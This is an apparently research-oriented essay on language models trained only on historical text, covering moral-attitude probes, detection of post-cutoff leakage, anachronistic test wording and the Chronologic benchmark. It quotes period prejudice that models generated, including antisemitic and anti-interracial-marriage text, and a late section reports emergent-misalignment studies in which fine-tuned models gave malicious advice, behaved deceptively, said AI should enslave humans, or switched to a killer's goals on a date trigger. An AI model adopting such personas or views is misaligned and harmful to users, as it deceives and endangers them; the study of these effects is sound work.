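Yakura and colleagues put moral questions to talkie and GPT-5.5 for the experiment mentioned earlier, in which conversations with talkie weakened people's belief that morals have declined. They began with about 420 survey questions, mostly from Gallup polls first conducted between 1935 and 1969. They added 44 from the General Social Survey, an American survey whose relevant questions start in 1972, choosing the question in each subject area on which opinion had changed most between the first and latest rounds.

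They then dropped questions that depended on later events or asked for something other than a moral judgment, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer. A question also had to make sense to readers in both 1930 and the present, and talkie had to respond to it with a verdict rather than a description. Forty-one questions survived, and the team chose twelve, eight from Gallup and four from the General Social Survey. They cover:

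- married women's paid work, and women in high political office
- contraception, abortion and euthanasia
- premarital relations, same-sex relations and marriage between people of different races
- the death penalty, the physical punishment of children and police permits for buying a gun
- the employment of an openly homosexual teacher

The team turned each question into an unfinished sentence with no moral vocabulary, so that the model had to supply the judgment. For example, a 1936 poll asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money "if she has a husband capable of supporting her". The new version began "A married woman taking a paying job", kept the condition about the husband, and left one blank for the judgment and another for the reason.

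The researchers asked each model for a one-word judgment and then for a reason of at most twelve words. They sampled each answer 25 times, plus once with the most probable wording, and picked one answer per question to represent the model, giving priority to the side it took most often. Talkie was clearly divided on euthanasia and on the punishment of children, so a single answer shows only part of its behaviour on those questions.

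The two models gave opposite answers to ten of the twelve questions. Talkie's answers described the death penalty for murder and hitting a misbehaving child as justifiable, and marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

The team warns against reading the ten out of twelve as a measure of how far morals have moved in a century, because it deliberately picked contested subjects. The four questions from the General Social Survey came from a list ranked by how much opinion had changed. In 94 of 300 initial samples, GPT-5.5 judged the question instead of taking a position, so the researchers restricted it to two possible verdicts. They did not restrict Talkie. An unrestricted comparison would have found fewer direct contradictions and more cases in which one model took a side and the other declined to.

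### What the participants did

The 240 participants first rated how much people valued being kind, honest, nice and good today, about 20 years ago and about 100 years ago. They then learned which kind of model they had and tried it out with two set questions and one of their own. After a practice item, they predicted the model's verdict and reason for four of the twelve questions, drawn at random, with up to three attempts at each. Another AI model scored each attempt from 0 to 5. An attempt got at least 3 if it predicted the right verdict, and 5 if it also gave essentially the same reason. At the end, participants talked freely with the model and repeated the ratings.

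In the talkie group, the average rating of people 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on the seven-point scale. In the GPT-5.5 group, it fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. Ratings of people today did not change significantly in either group. Participants who predicted talkie's answers well did not change their views noticeably more than those who predicted them badly.

In the free conversations, participants mostly asked talkie about subjects on which they expected the past to differ, such as women, race and homosexuality. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that these subjects may have driven the change, rather than anything about kindness or honesty in general.

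The experiment measures an effect on living people that does not depend on whether talkie's answers were typical of 1930. A model that exaggerated the prejudices of the time would also have lowered the ratings, perhaps by more.

### Old polls as a check

To get evidence about talkie itself, the team compared its majority verdicts with the oldest available result for each of the eight Gallup questions, and the two agreed on five. Excluding the abortion question, on which the 1962 poll asked about a specific case while the new sentence was general, they agreed on five of seven.

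This agreement is weak evidence that talkie's views fit its period. Coin tosses would match the polls on at least five of eight questions about 36% of the time, and on at least five of seven about 23% of the time. The check is at least fair, because the researchers did not use the poll results to select questions or answers. They treat the agreement as evidence about talkie's "voice" rather than as a test against the opinions of its own era, because scientific polling began only in the mid-1930s and some of the questions date from the 1960s.

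The three disagreements are just as hard to interpret. Opinion may have changed between 1930 and the date of the poll. Talkie may have learned the view of an earlier generation, since much of its text is decades older than its cutoff. People who wrote books may have thought differently from people who answered pollsters. Later text or later training may also have changed the model's answers. The researchers don't list the three questions or report the direction of the mismatch, and these details would have narrowed the possibilities. For example, if talkie's answer was more permissive than the result of a 1960s poll, later influence would be a more plausible explanation.

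Yakura and colleagues are also inconsistent about which version of talkie answered. They describe the deployed system as instruction-tuned in one appendix, but write in another that the historical model "has no instruction tuning and cannot be instructed". The participants' conversations suggest that they talked to the chat version. If that version also gave the twelve answers, feedback from a modern Claude model influenced them, and the comparison with the polls tests the combined effect of old books and that feedback.

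### Ranke-4B on women's employment and homosexuality

The Zurich group, Göttlich and colleagues, has published answers from Ranke-4B-1913 on several moral and political subjects, including women's employment and homosexuality. The group claims that its time-locked models "more reliably reproduce period-specific beliefs, uncertainties, and normative judgments" than modern models prompted to answer as if they were in the past.

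A few published answers can illustrate this claim, but they can't establish it unless the reader also knows how often the model gives each one. The check the group has described covers only facts. In the Hacker News exchange between vintermann and DGoettlich (2025), the developer explains that the team tests during training whether the model learns facts from before the cutoff but not facts from after it. A model could pass that test and still have picked up the moral tone of the conversations used to tune it.

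Europeans were already arguing in public about homosexuality and the women's movement by 1913. *Anna Ruling* (Leidinger, 2004) describes a speech on both that Anna Rüling gave in Berlin on 9 October 1904, at the annual assembly of the Scientific-Humanitarian Committee, which usually drew about 300 people. Leidinger counts it among the first political speeches by a lesbian activist on how the two causes were related. The record is fuller for later cutoffs. German History in Documents and Images' *Gender and Sexuality* includes a 1927 advertisement for queer publications and an invitation to a 1929 committee meeting on repealing Paragraph 175, the German law against homosexuality.

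A sympathetic answer about homosexuality from Ranke-4B-1913 would not prove leakage, because a minority of people held that view at the time. A tester should check whether the model gives it in 2% of its answers or in 60%. A hostile answer would not rule out leakage either. If a modern model wrote or edited any of the tuning conversations, they may contain its imitation of how people talked in 1913, which could be harsher and more uniform than actual speech of the time.

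### Antisemitic text from the Polish models

Kocur tested the Polish models for prejudice with some prompts that named a subject and others that left it open. Given the opening phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia" in period Polish spelling, two of the models in *Wieszcz-XIX* continued in the style of a newspaper column. The model with 107 million weights produced a hostile stereotype of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The model with 349 million weights wrote what looks like a dry population report with invented numbers. It put the number of foreign Jews in a province at 700,000, then a few lines later put the province's total Jewish population at 82,000.

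Both models learned from the same text, so later material cannot explain why one answer was openly hostile and the other dry. With only one sample from each, the difference may be due to chance. Two period models from different developers could differ in the same way, and a reader might easily misattribute the milder answer to modern influence.

Kocur then gave the larger model 2,577 neutral openings from documents that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group. The model mentioned such a group in 320 of its continuations, or 12.4%. Kocur read 32 of these in random order against a written definition of prejudice and judged three to be prejudiced. If those 32 are typical, about 1% of all the continuations were prejudiced, but the sample is so small that the true figure could be a third of that or more than twice that.

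Five present-day AI models also judged 301 continuations, using the same definition. The strictest found prejudice in 39.9% of them and the most lenient in 6.3%. A developer who used only one AI judge could therefore report very different rates depending on the model chosen, and Kocur relied on the hand count instead.

Kocur concludes that the prejudice is evidence that the model has learned how Polish print of the period sounded, and that removing the prejudice would make the model less useful for historical research. But Kocur also considers it dangerous in a product that might produce prejudiced sentences for people who did not ask for them, and therefore advises against any public chat service without a filter and a clear explanation of what the model is.

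The antisemitic text suggests that nobody has sanitised the model, but it is not evidence of when the sources were written, because Polish writers kept publishing antisemitic texts after 1918. The training collection contains some works from the decades after 1918, and the model would probably have produced much the same column if the collection had contained more of them.

### Designing a probe for attitudes

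A single answer shows little, so a useful anachronism probe for attitudes has to compare many answers from several sources. It starts with an issue on which dated evidence shows that opinion changed after the cutoff, because models with and without leakage will give the same answers if opinion did not change. Repeated polls are the best evidence of a change, but they begin too late to show what opinion was at a 1913 or 1930 cutoff.

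The questions should cover issues on which opinion has moved in different directions. If the modern answer were always the more permissive one, the questions would partly measure how permissive a model is in general. Many progressives before 1914, for example, supported eugenics, which lost most of its respectability after the Second World War. A 1913 model that condemns eugenics in the language of human rights is therefore more likely to have leakage than one that praises it.

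The tester should record the verdict and the reason separately, as Yakura and colleagues did by leaving a blank for each. The reason is often better evidence of the date than the verdict. People have defended married women's work for well over a century, but a defence that mentions "work-life balance" is unlikely to come from 1913.

Recording which side an answer takes is also easier than deciding whether it is prejudiced. When three people scored 60 practice predictions for Yakura and colleagues by side and reason, their scores never differed by more than one point on the six-point scale. Kocur's AI judges had to identify prejudice, and their results differed more than sixfold. With either method, raters shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, since they may read it differently if they know it came from a 1913 model rather than a 2026 one.

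The same questions should then go to three versions of the model:

- **The base version** shows what the training text supports, in the voices that the prompt brings out.
- **The chat version** shows what users will see. Where it differs from the base version, post-training is the main suspect.
- **The modern twin** shows what the same design produces from present-day text. It belongs beside the base version, because a comparison with the chat version would mix the effects of text and tuning.

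Levine and colleagues have released all three for talkie, and Yakura and colleagues name the twin as a closer control than GPT-5.5 for future experiments. The twin is still an imperfect control because web pages differ from old books and law reports in more than their date. Unfinished sentences suit this comparison well because a base model can complete them without having learned to answer questions.

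Finally, the tester should check the answers against period sources, and ideally against the training text. Rüling's speech shows that somebody in 1904 held a view, but a German speech may not be in an English-language model's training text. Luo and colleagues have released TypewriterLM's training data, so anyone can search it for a particular argument.

### Married women's work, step by step

The 1936 poll question on married women's work is a good candidate for a probe of talkie. Suppose a tester gives each model ten versions of the unfinished sentence, since the wording alone can change the result, and measures how often the completions express approval. The invented figures below show four possible outcomes.

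| Outcome | Base version | Chat version | Modern twin | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 18% | 80% | no visible influence of later values |
| B | 15% | 60% | 80% | post-training changed the verdict |
| C | 55% | 58% | 80% | strong support in the old text, a large leak, or prompts that bring out unusual writers |
| D | 75% | 76% | 78% | the sentences don't separate the periods |

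Outcome A would be encouraging, but it would not rule out a leak. To see why, let $a$ be the share of early text on the subject that approves, $b$ the share of late text that approves, and $m$ the share of all text on the subject that is late. If the model simply reflects the mixture, it approves with probability

$$(1-m)\,a + m\,b.$$

With $a = 15\%$ and $b = 90\%$, a leak that makes up 1% of the text on the subject raises approval from 15% to 15.75%. To detect that change reliably by counting, a tester would need about 36,000 answers from the leaky model and as many from a clean copy. Reading the probabilities from the model would make counting unnecessary, but the tester would still need the clean copy.

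A few late documents were apparently enough to teach talkie about Roosevelt's presidency, but a handful about wives and wages are outnumbered by thousands of older ones. A small leak of later values is therefore hard to detect, but it also has little effect on the average answer. It could matter more for a narrow question that the older text barely covers.

The same formula helps with outcome C. For approval to reach 55%, late documents would have to make up 53% of all the text on the subject:

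$$m = \frac{0.55 - 0.15}{0.90 - 0.15} \approx 53\%.$$

A leak of that size would almost certainly show up in tests of facts too. If those tests find only traces of leakage, the tester should doubt the assumption that just 15% of the early text expresses approval, and check it against what people wrote at the time.

Women's paid work was a serious subject in print before either cutoff. In December 1913, Morley signed the preface to a survey of women's professions for the Fabian Women's Group, a British socialist circle. The survey covers careers including teaching and acting, and includes a table from the Central Bureau for the Employment of Women, but it doesn't show what its readers thought of wives in particular. In the 1920s, Kirchwey, Russell and colleagues published a collection of essays on changing sexual morality, with titles such as "Modern Marriage" and "Women—Free for What?". Its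 contributors included Charlotte Perkins Gilman, who had long argued that wives should earn their own living.

The tester can then compare the reasons given in the approving answers with such sources. The argument that a trained woman's skill should not go to waste would fit the debates of the time. If many answers use arguments or phrases that no early source contains, the case for leakage is much stronger, even though each verdict on its own could be genuine.

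Outcome B is the easiest to act on. The two versions share the same training text, so post-training must have changed the answer, perhaps only by making the model write in a different voice. A researcher could use the base version for this subject and warn users about the chat version.

A low approval rate is also weak evidence that a model is free of leakage, because opposition to working wives lasted long after both cutoffs. The American Historical Association's *Do You Want Your Wife to Work after the War?* (1944), a discussion pamphlet for American soldiers, argues that women have a capacity for work similar to men's, yet still treats a wife's job as a question for her husband to consider. A misdated household manual from the 1950s could make a model's answers more hostile to working wives, and a tester who expected leakage to sound modern would mistake that hostility for evidence of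 no leakage.

Talkie shows that an offensive answer and a leak can occur in the same model. It generated an answer disapproving of interracial marriage in terms that few publishers would print today, and it can also identify which laws Franklin Roosevelt signed.

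## Modern wording in test questions

The wording of a question can also make an answer sound modern. If a tester asks a model with a 1913 cutoff for its opinion of the welfare state, the answer will use a phrase that became common in the 1940s and may sensibly describe what such a state would do. That doesn't show a leak, because the tester supplied the idea.

### Facts and concepts in the question

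One recall question in History-Event describes the event as "Civil Rights Act abolishes segregation in the USA", which gives the model the act's name, its effect and the country. An earlier version of TypewriterLM generated the year 1964 and a statement that the act removed barriers to social services and educational facilities. Only the year is good evidence of a leak, because a model could infer the statement from the question, since removing such barriers is roughly what abolishing segregation means.

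A clean model could also have written a fluent answer. Congress passed civil rights acts in 1866 and 1875, and the second banned racial discrimination in inns, theatres and public transport. A model that took the question to be about the 1875 act could describe equal access to public places and be partly right about the 1964 act by accident. Its answer would fail the strict criterion because of the year but might pass the relaxed one. Luo and colleagues told the AI judge not to accept "a plausible-sounding guess" under the strict criterion but did not repeat that phrase under the relaxed one. Some of the post-cutoff answers that passed the relaxed criterion may therefore be inferences from the question.

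Talkie's reply about the New Deal has the same weakness. The question stated that a "New Deal" began in America, and talkie answered that Congress passed a bill in 1933 to set up a national economic council that would plan social and economic reconstruction. The year is right, but the rest could be a guess at what a new deal for a country might involve.

Levine and colleagues' question about the president in 1936, which exposed talkie's information about Roosevelt, was better designed. It included a year after the model's cutoff but no name, party or policy, so those had to come from the model.

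Names can also mislead a tester. Suppose someone asks a model with a 1913 cutoff, such as Ranke-4B-1913, who Adolf Hitler was. Hitler was an unknown 24-year-old in 1913, so a model without leakage should have no information about him. But the question implies that he was notable, and his name is German, so a model trained to answer questions may well invent a biography of a German professor, general or politician. If it invents a politician, the tester could mistake the answer for a leak. One safeguard is to ask the same question about twenty made-up German names. If the model describes a quarter of those as politicians too, describing Hitler as one is no evidence that its training data included text about him.

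Modern concepts are harder to spot than modern names because the words may all be old. "Sexual harassment" became a common phrase in the 1970s, but a model with a 1913 cutoff has both words in its training data and can combine them into a rough meaning. Its answer will probably be disapproving, because "harassment" implies that the conduct is wrong. A tester who asks "Is sexual harassment in factories a serious matter?" and gets a firm yes has learned very little about attitudes in 1913.

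Some later words are entirely new to a period model. Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens from its own training text so that it would contain no modern words. A word coined after 1913 is therefore split into fragments, and the model has to infer its meaning from them and the rest of the question.

### Words that have changed meaning

Old words with new meanings can cause more trouble because the model confidently answers in the old sense. In *Talkie*, a Hacker News discussion of the model, a user posted an exchange about the future of computers. In 1930 a computer was usually a person who did calculations for a living, and talkie predicted steady office work from ten to six. Asked next about "digital computers", it described people who "perform their operations by means of the fingers alone".

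Modern wording in a moral question can produce a misleading answer that is hard to spot. Until well into the twentieth century, "making love" could mean courting. If a tester asks a model with a 1913 cutoff whether an unmarried couple may make love, and it replies that they may with the parents' consent, the tester could record a permissive attitude to sex before marriage when the reply was only about courtship.

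A tester can check for this by asking the model to define the word, as Luo and colleagues did with TypewriterLM for nine words whose meanings changed during industrialization. The model's definition of "coach" was a vehicle drawn by two horses, with no mention of railway carriages, and its definition of "matches" left out the kind used to light fires. Its definition of "train", however, described cars pulled by a locomotive. The team points out that a word can have several senses in the model and that the prompt affects which one appears, so a tester should ask about the word in the sentence that the test will use. Asking "What does it mean for a couple to make love?" would have exposed the problem above.

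### Which year the model answers from

A question about right and wrong usually doesn't mention a date. A person answers it from the present, but a period model is trained on texts from different decades, none of which is its present. Talkie's typical answer to "what year is it?" was around 1860, so an undated moral question may well get a mid-Victorian answer.

Adding a date to the question doesn't necessarily solve this. When someone asked talkie about the world in 2026, it predicted a Europe of a billion people and steamships linking London and New York in ten days, according to The Decoder. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five days. The forecast seems like one written several decades earlier, when ten days was still impressive. The model responded with a prediction, but did not use 1930 as its starting point.

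A question about the future can also produce answers that look like leaks. When asked where a second world war might start, talkie named China and Japan among the possible flashpoints. Japan invaded Manchuria in September 1931, nine months after the cutoff. But the question called for a guess, and newspapers in the 1920s often discussed tension between the two countries. To count the answer as hindsight, a tester would have to show that talkie picks the right countries more often than its sources did.

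Dates can have much larger effects on a modern model that has learned to connect them with a character. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) quotes a description of an experiment based on the *Terminator* films, in which the same robot is a killer in the first film and a protector in the second. Researchers trained a model on the protector's goals. When they told it the year was 1984, the year of the first film, it adopted the killer's goals.

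Old vocabulary may have a similar effect. A reader commenting on that post describes a related result in which GPT-4.1 was trained to give old names for birds and then took on a nineteenth-century persona on other subjects. The reader argues that this happens because the model's training text contains many nineteenth-century speakers, but none who sound that way only when naming birds. Both results involve extra training, so they don't show that one old-fashioned question would change an ordinary model this much, but they are a reason to check whether period wording makes a modern model play the part of someone from the past.

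### Rewriting everyday questions in older prose

The effects described so far concern particular facts, words and dates. Luo and colleagues tested whether a question's general style matters too. They used HellaSwag, a benchmark of 10,042 short descriptions of everyday activities. For each one, the model picks the most plausible of four continuations, so guessing would score about 25%.

A keyword search first removed items that needed knowledge or cultural background from after 1800. This left 5,362 items about activities such as cooking, fishing, looking after animals and family life. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rewrote items in 1800s prose, with instructions to keep the activity and difficulty the same. For example, "baking cookies" could become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The final set had 2,048 rewritten items.

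They tested three period models and two modern ones: OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, with 1.55 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B.

| Model | All items | Everyday topics only | Rewritten | Change after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, base | 36.1% | 36.2% | 40.0% | +3.8 |
| GPT-1900, base | 32.3% | 32.3% | 36.0% | +3.7 |
| Talkie, base | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% | +1.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% | −7.0 |
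| Qwen3-4B | 65.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% | −12.2 |

Removing modern topics made almost no difference, except for a small gain by talkie. Rewriting the items made a significant difference to every model except talkie, with the period models' scores rising and the modern models' falling. GPT-2 XL's lead over TypewriterLM shrank from 12.0 points to 1.2, and Qwen3-4B's lead over talkie shrank from 15.0 points to 1.7. Much of the large gap in everyday reasoning between TypewriterLM and GPT-2 XL on the original items therefore seems to come from the language of the test.

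The size of each change is less certain than it looks in the table, because the last two score columns cover different items. Luo and colleagues don't explain why only 38% of the everyday items are in the rewritten set. In their significance tests, they rightly compared the old and new forms of each of the 2,048 items, but don't report the scores on the old forms alone. If those items were easier than average, the rewording didn't cause all of TypewriterLM's gain.

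Comparing two models mostly avoids this problem, since both answered the same items. TypewriterLM gained 3.8 points while GPT-2 XL lost 7.0, so TypewriterLM improved by 10.8 points relative to GPT-2 XL. An easier set of items would probably have raised both scores.

The rewriting also changed the setting, for example from a modern kitchen to a hearth, so the experiment can't separate the effect of old words from that of old surroundings. The items were rewritten by Claude, a 2026 model, and Underwood and colleagues found that a modern model's imitation of period prose did not match the real thing. Genuine period prose might have helped the period models more.

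Claude's rewriting may also have changed the difficulty of some items. A language model wrote the wrong endings in HellaSwag, and they sometimes contain small oddities that help a reader rule them out. If Claude removed those oddities, the modern models would have lost points for a reason unrelated to the age of the language. The team could test this by asking Claude to paraphrase the same items in present-day English. If GPT-2 XL lost several points on those paraphrases too, part of its drop would come from the rewriting itself.

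Talkie's flat result is harder to explain. Its training text includes newspapers and runs to 1930, so it may handle both styles fairly well. Talkie is also the largest of the three period models and may depend less on familiar phrasing. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

The results also affect how we should interpret recall tests. History-Event's descriptions are written in the compressed present tense of a modern timeline. If that style makes it harder for TypewriterLM to recognise a battle in its training data, the test will underestimate its recall of events before the cutoff. The style could also hide leaked knowledge of events after the cutoff. Rewriting the descriptions of older events in period prose would show how much the modern wording lowers recall, but Luo and colleagues report no such test.

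### Removing anachronistic questions

Many questions in standard benchmarks are unsuitable for a period model, even when rewritten well. Luo and colleagues filtered AlpacaEval, IFEval and HellaSwag and had to drop about half of each.

Levine and colleagues measured how such questions affect talkie's score on knowledge tests by comparing talkie with its modern twin, trained with the same amount of computation. Talkie scored lower, but removing questions that were anachronistic from the perspective of 1930, which it was never supposed to be able to answer, roughly halved the gap.

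The announcement doesn't explain how the team decided which questions were anachronistic. A filter for subjects that postdate the model's cutoff would remove a question about television but keep one about the boiling point of water, even if its wording came from a modern school test. If talkie does worse on such wording, the test also accounts for some of the remaining half of the gap.

This effect seems small for talkie, because rewriting the HellaSwag questions raised its score by only 1.1 points. The team's own explanations, poor transcription and a different mix of subjects in the training text, are therefore more likely. But HellaSwag tests everyday reasoning, and modern wording could lower scores more on questions about scientific facts. Rewriting the remaining knowledge questions and giving them to both talkie and its twin would show whether it does.

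Filtering out anachronistic questions also removes a way to detect leaks. A question about television is useless for measuring what talkie learned from old books, but a correct answer would be good evidence that later text got into the training data. Testers should therefore move these questions to a separate leakage test instead of discarding them.

### Tests that the model can't understand

A period model may also pass a safety test because it cannot interpret the test. This problem arises in testing for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws. The resulting models gave malicious advice, behaved deceptively and stated that AI should enslave humans,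 although none of this was related to code.

Owain Evans, one of the researchers, thinks such a model is most likely playing a role, according to an interview by Qureshi. Under this explanation, training on flawed code makes the model more likely to write as a character who would sabotage someone's program. This can happen only if the model has learned from its earlier training that the code is harmful.

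In the Python experiment by Levine and colleagues, the models trained on old text could write very short programs after seeing examples. One model turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This shows some grasp of the pattern, but nothing in books from before 1931 could teach Talkie that a missing password check endangers the people who use a program.

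If talkie stayed polite after being trained on insecure code, that would not show that old text makes a model resistant to emergent misalignment. A fair test would use wrongdoing that people in 1930 would have recognised, such as household manuals that recommend poisonous remedies or letters that persuade widows to buy worthless shares. If talkie became malicious only after training on these examples, the unsuitability of the insecure code would explain its earlier good behaviour.

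The questions used to detect misalignment need the same adjustment. Qureshi mentions a misaligned model that added Hitler's cabinet to the guest list for a historical dinner party. A 1930 model with no leakage couldn't do this, since that cabinet took office in 1933. A tester who looked only for Nazis would miss a guest list of Nero and notorious nineteenth-century poisoners. Statements about AI enslaving humans are also unlikely from a model whose training text predates digital computers, so the tester might ask about the powers of kings or employers instead.

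The tester should also train talkie on harmless period manuals of the same length and style as a control. Without it, the tester couldn't rule out that a change in talkie's answers came from any further training on old advice books, which can be harsh by present standards even when their writers meant well.

### Asking in both period and modern terms

A tester can measure how wording affects answers to moral questions by asking the period model and its modern twin each question in both period and modern terms. Yakura and colleagues reduced the problem by removing the moral vocabulary from their twelve moral questions, and *Chronologic* adds descriptions of the context, but neither step measures how much the remaining wording matters.

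Take these two unfinished sentences:

- **Period wording:** "A foreman who presses his attentions on an unwilling girl in his employ should ..."
- **Modern wording:** "A manager who sexually harasses a junior colleague should ..."

The tester collects many completions of each and counts how often the man loses his job. Let $P_o$ and $P_m$ be the period model's shares with the old and modern wording, and $T_o$ and $T_m$ the twin's. The difference between the two wording effects is

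$$D = (P_m - P_o) - (T_m - T_o).$$

The table shows four possible results. All the figures are invented.

| Result | Period model, old wording | Period model, modern wording | Twin, old wording | Twin, modern wording | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 0 |
| B | 25% | 60% | 73% | 75% | +33 |
| C | 70% | 72% | 73% | 75% | 0 |
| D | 25% | 27% | 40% | 75% | −33 |

In result A, the modern wording raises each model's share by 25 points. The phrase "sexually harasses" makes the conduct sound worse, whatever text a model was trained on. The period model is 25 points below the twin with either wording, so the difference between them doesn't depend on the wording.

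In result B, the modern wording changes only the period model's answers. A tester who used just the modern sentence would report 60% and might suspect that later values had leaked in. The old sentence gives 25%, which probably reflects the training text more accurately.

Result C has the same *D* as result A, but in result C the period model gives the stricter verdict even when the question contains no modern terms, so the wording can't explain it. The tester should then look for leaked text, effects of post-training or genuine support for dismissal in the old sources. Because *D* measures only the effect of wording, the tester also has to check the share with the old wording.

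In result D, the old wording lowers the twin's share by 35 points. The twin may be imitating an old-fashioned writer, as the bird-name result suggests a modern model might. The gap between the two models is 15 points with the old wording and 48 with the modern wording. Neither figure measures only the difference between past and present attitudes, and the tester should report both.

Percentage points become misleading near 0% or 100%, because a model that already gives a verdict 95% of the time can't rise by another 25 points. Odds are a better comparison in those cases. In result A, the modern wording triples the odds of dismissal in both models, so the conclusion is the same.

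*D* also needs more answers than a single percentage, since it combines four uncertain numbers. If the tester collects *n* completions for each of the four shares in result A, the standard error of *D* is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1875 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.1875}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.875}{n}}.$$

With 200 completions each, the 95% margin is about 13 points either way, and with 1,000 it is about 6. But more completions don't help if the two sentences describe different things. "Presses his attentions" could suggest a clumsy courtship, while "sexually harasses" also covers assault. The tester should write ten or more pairs for each subject and check whether they give similar results. It would also be better to take the old versions from period newspapers or advice columns than from a modern model.

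Result B still has two possible explanations. The phrase "sexually harasses" may raise the share because it already condemns the conduct. Or it may resemble wording in a few late documents that got into the training text, so that the model draws on them only when the question uses modern wording. To separate these explanations, the tester can add a third sentence that condemns the conduct in old words, such as "A foreman who basely torments a girl in his employ should ...". If that sentence also gives about 60%, the condemnation is enough to explain the change. If it gives 25% and the developers have released the training text, the tester should search that text for the modern phrase.

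## Chronologic: period models compared with modern models asked to speak from the past

A modern model that could answer as if the year were 1913 would spare researchers most of the problems described so far. They would not have to date a million scanned books, and the model would be far more capable than talkie. But its training data also covers the years since 1913, so an instruction or further training would have to keep that material out of its answers.

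### Prompting and fine-tuning a modern model

Underwood and colleagues tried the easiest method first. They gave GPT-4o paragraphs from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the year, and asked it to continue in the same style. They compared it with GPT-1914, a small period model they had trained on books from 1880 to 1914. Another model, trained to date prose by its wording, then estimated a year for each continuation.

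GPT-4o's continuations mostly looked like twenty-first-century text. The divergence between their estimated dates and those of genuine passages was 0.310, compared with 0.006 for GPT-1914 (zero would mean identical distributions). Giving GPT-4o twenty examples of period prose instead of one didn't help, with a divergence of 0.350.

Fine-tuning worked much better. After further training on about 2,000 pairs of passages and continuations from the same decade, the smaller GPT-4o-mini reached 0.002, slightly better than the period model. But the automated judge could only estimate dates, probably from coarse features of style, so the team also asked human readers.

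The researchers chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One was an encyclopedia entry on Alsace, then part of Germany, and another was on beri-beri, which writers of the time often blamed on a fungus. They wrote a question for each passage and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the pairs, always holding out the questions it would be tested on. Three experts judged whether each answer was plausible for 1914. The experts found this hard, partly because they had to decide how ethnocentric a writer of 1914 ought to sound.

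The team therefore gave a new group of experts four unlabelled answers to each question and asked which one came from a period source.

| Source of the answer | Judged plausible for 1914 | Picked as the genuine passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 80% | 30% |
| Genuine passage | not tested | 56% |

Readers picked the genuine passage 83 times and the fine-tuned model's 45 times. They would have picked the two equally often if they had been unable to tell them apart. The plausibility figures are also slightly inflated, because the experts did not penalize disclaimers such as "I am not familiar with *x* as of 1914", which appeared in up to a fifth of some models' answers.

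The team tentatively concluded that reliable simulation of the past may require training on period text from the start. This conclusion rests on ruling out other methods, since the human readers never saw GPT-1914's writing, which the team admits is less fluent and cogent than real prose. The team also calls training on period text the only method guaranteed to avoid anachronism, but that is true only if every document is dated correctly.

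Fittschen and colleagues provide more direct evidence that fine-tuning on period text can leave modern knowledge in a model. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on text from 1750 to 1820 and trained a small model from scratch on the same text. They then had both models predict the last word of sentences that used words in later senses. For a sentence about cars, the fine-tuned model ranked "pound" as the most likely ending, while the model trained from scratch ranked it as very unlikely. The period text could not have taught either model that sense, so the fine-tuned model must have kept it from its original training.

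### What Chronologic tests

In September 2026 Underwood, Nelson, Wilkens and four others published *Chronologic*, which compares period models with modern ones. Its 866 questions come from 187 English texts of 1831 to 1930, including diaries, textbooks, trial records and novels. The team avoided famous authors, whose work commercial models might have memorized. To check for memorization, they blanked out 60 unusual names in 16 of the books, and four modern models restored none of them in 240 attempts.

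Each question comes with a description of its context. For example, one asks how central Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, and its context is a 1922 history by the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu. The authentic answer credits Indians, who had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his minute on education. One of the wrong answers is also genuine, but it comes from an official British report of 1882 and credits Macaulay. A model that only produced a general "Victorian" voice would have no basis for choosing between them.

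In 359 of the questions, the model has to supply a missing phrase or sentence. In another 273, it has to write a new passage or a line of dialogue. A further 234 test its knowledge, its inference and whether it declines questions that nobody could have answered at the time.

### Scoring by likelihood

With an open model, the team can measure the probability of the authentic answer and of several wrong ones without asking the model to write anything. They report accuracy, meaning how often an authentic answer comes out as the most probable, and a Brier score, which also takes the other probabilities into account. If a question has $k$ possible answers, $p_i$ is the probability given to answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the authentic answer and 0 for the others, the usual form averaged over answers is

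$$B = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A perfect score is 0, so lower is better.

| Model | Missing text | New passages | Knowledge and inference | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% | 0.1574 |
| Talkie, chat | 37.4% | 23.8% | 25.1% | 0.1593 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 36.2% | 14.9% | 34.4% | 0.1601 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8% | 8.8% | 38.0% | 0.1607 |
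| Qwen 3.5 35B, base | 12.6% | 8.0% | 37.1% | 0.1623 |
| Talkie's modern twin | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% | 0.1627 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6% | 9.5% | 37.0% | 0.1628 |

Talkie's base version has the best result in every column, although Qwen 2.5 72B has more than five times as many weights. But the Brier scores are all very close together, and none is good. A model that gave five answers equal probabilities would score 0.16 by the formula above. This baseline is rough because the number of answers varies, but it supports the team's view that no model they tested is yet a reliable basis for research.

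Accuracy separates the models more clearly. On missing text, most modern models do worse than random guessing, because the authentic answers are long, and models trained on recent text assign low probability to old-fashioned prose. Some of talkie's lead therefore comes from familiarity with the language, as in the experiment that rewrote everyday questions in older prose. Modern models also wrote some of the wrong answers, which may make other modern models especially likely to choose them.

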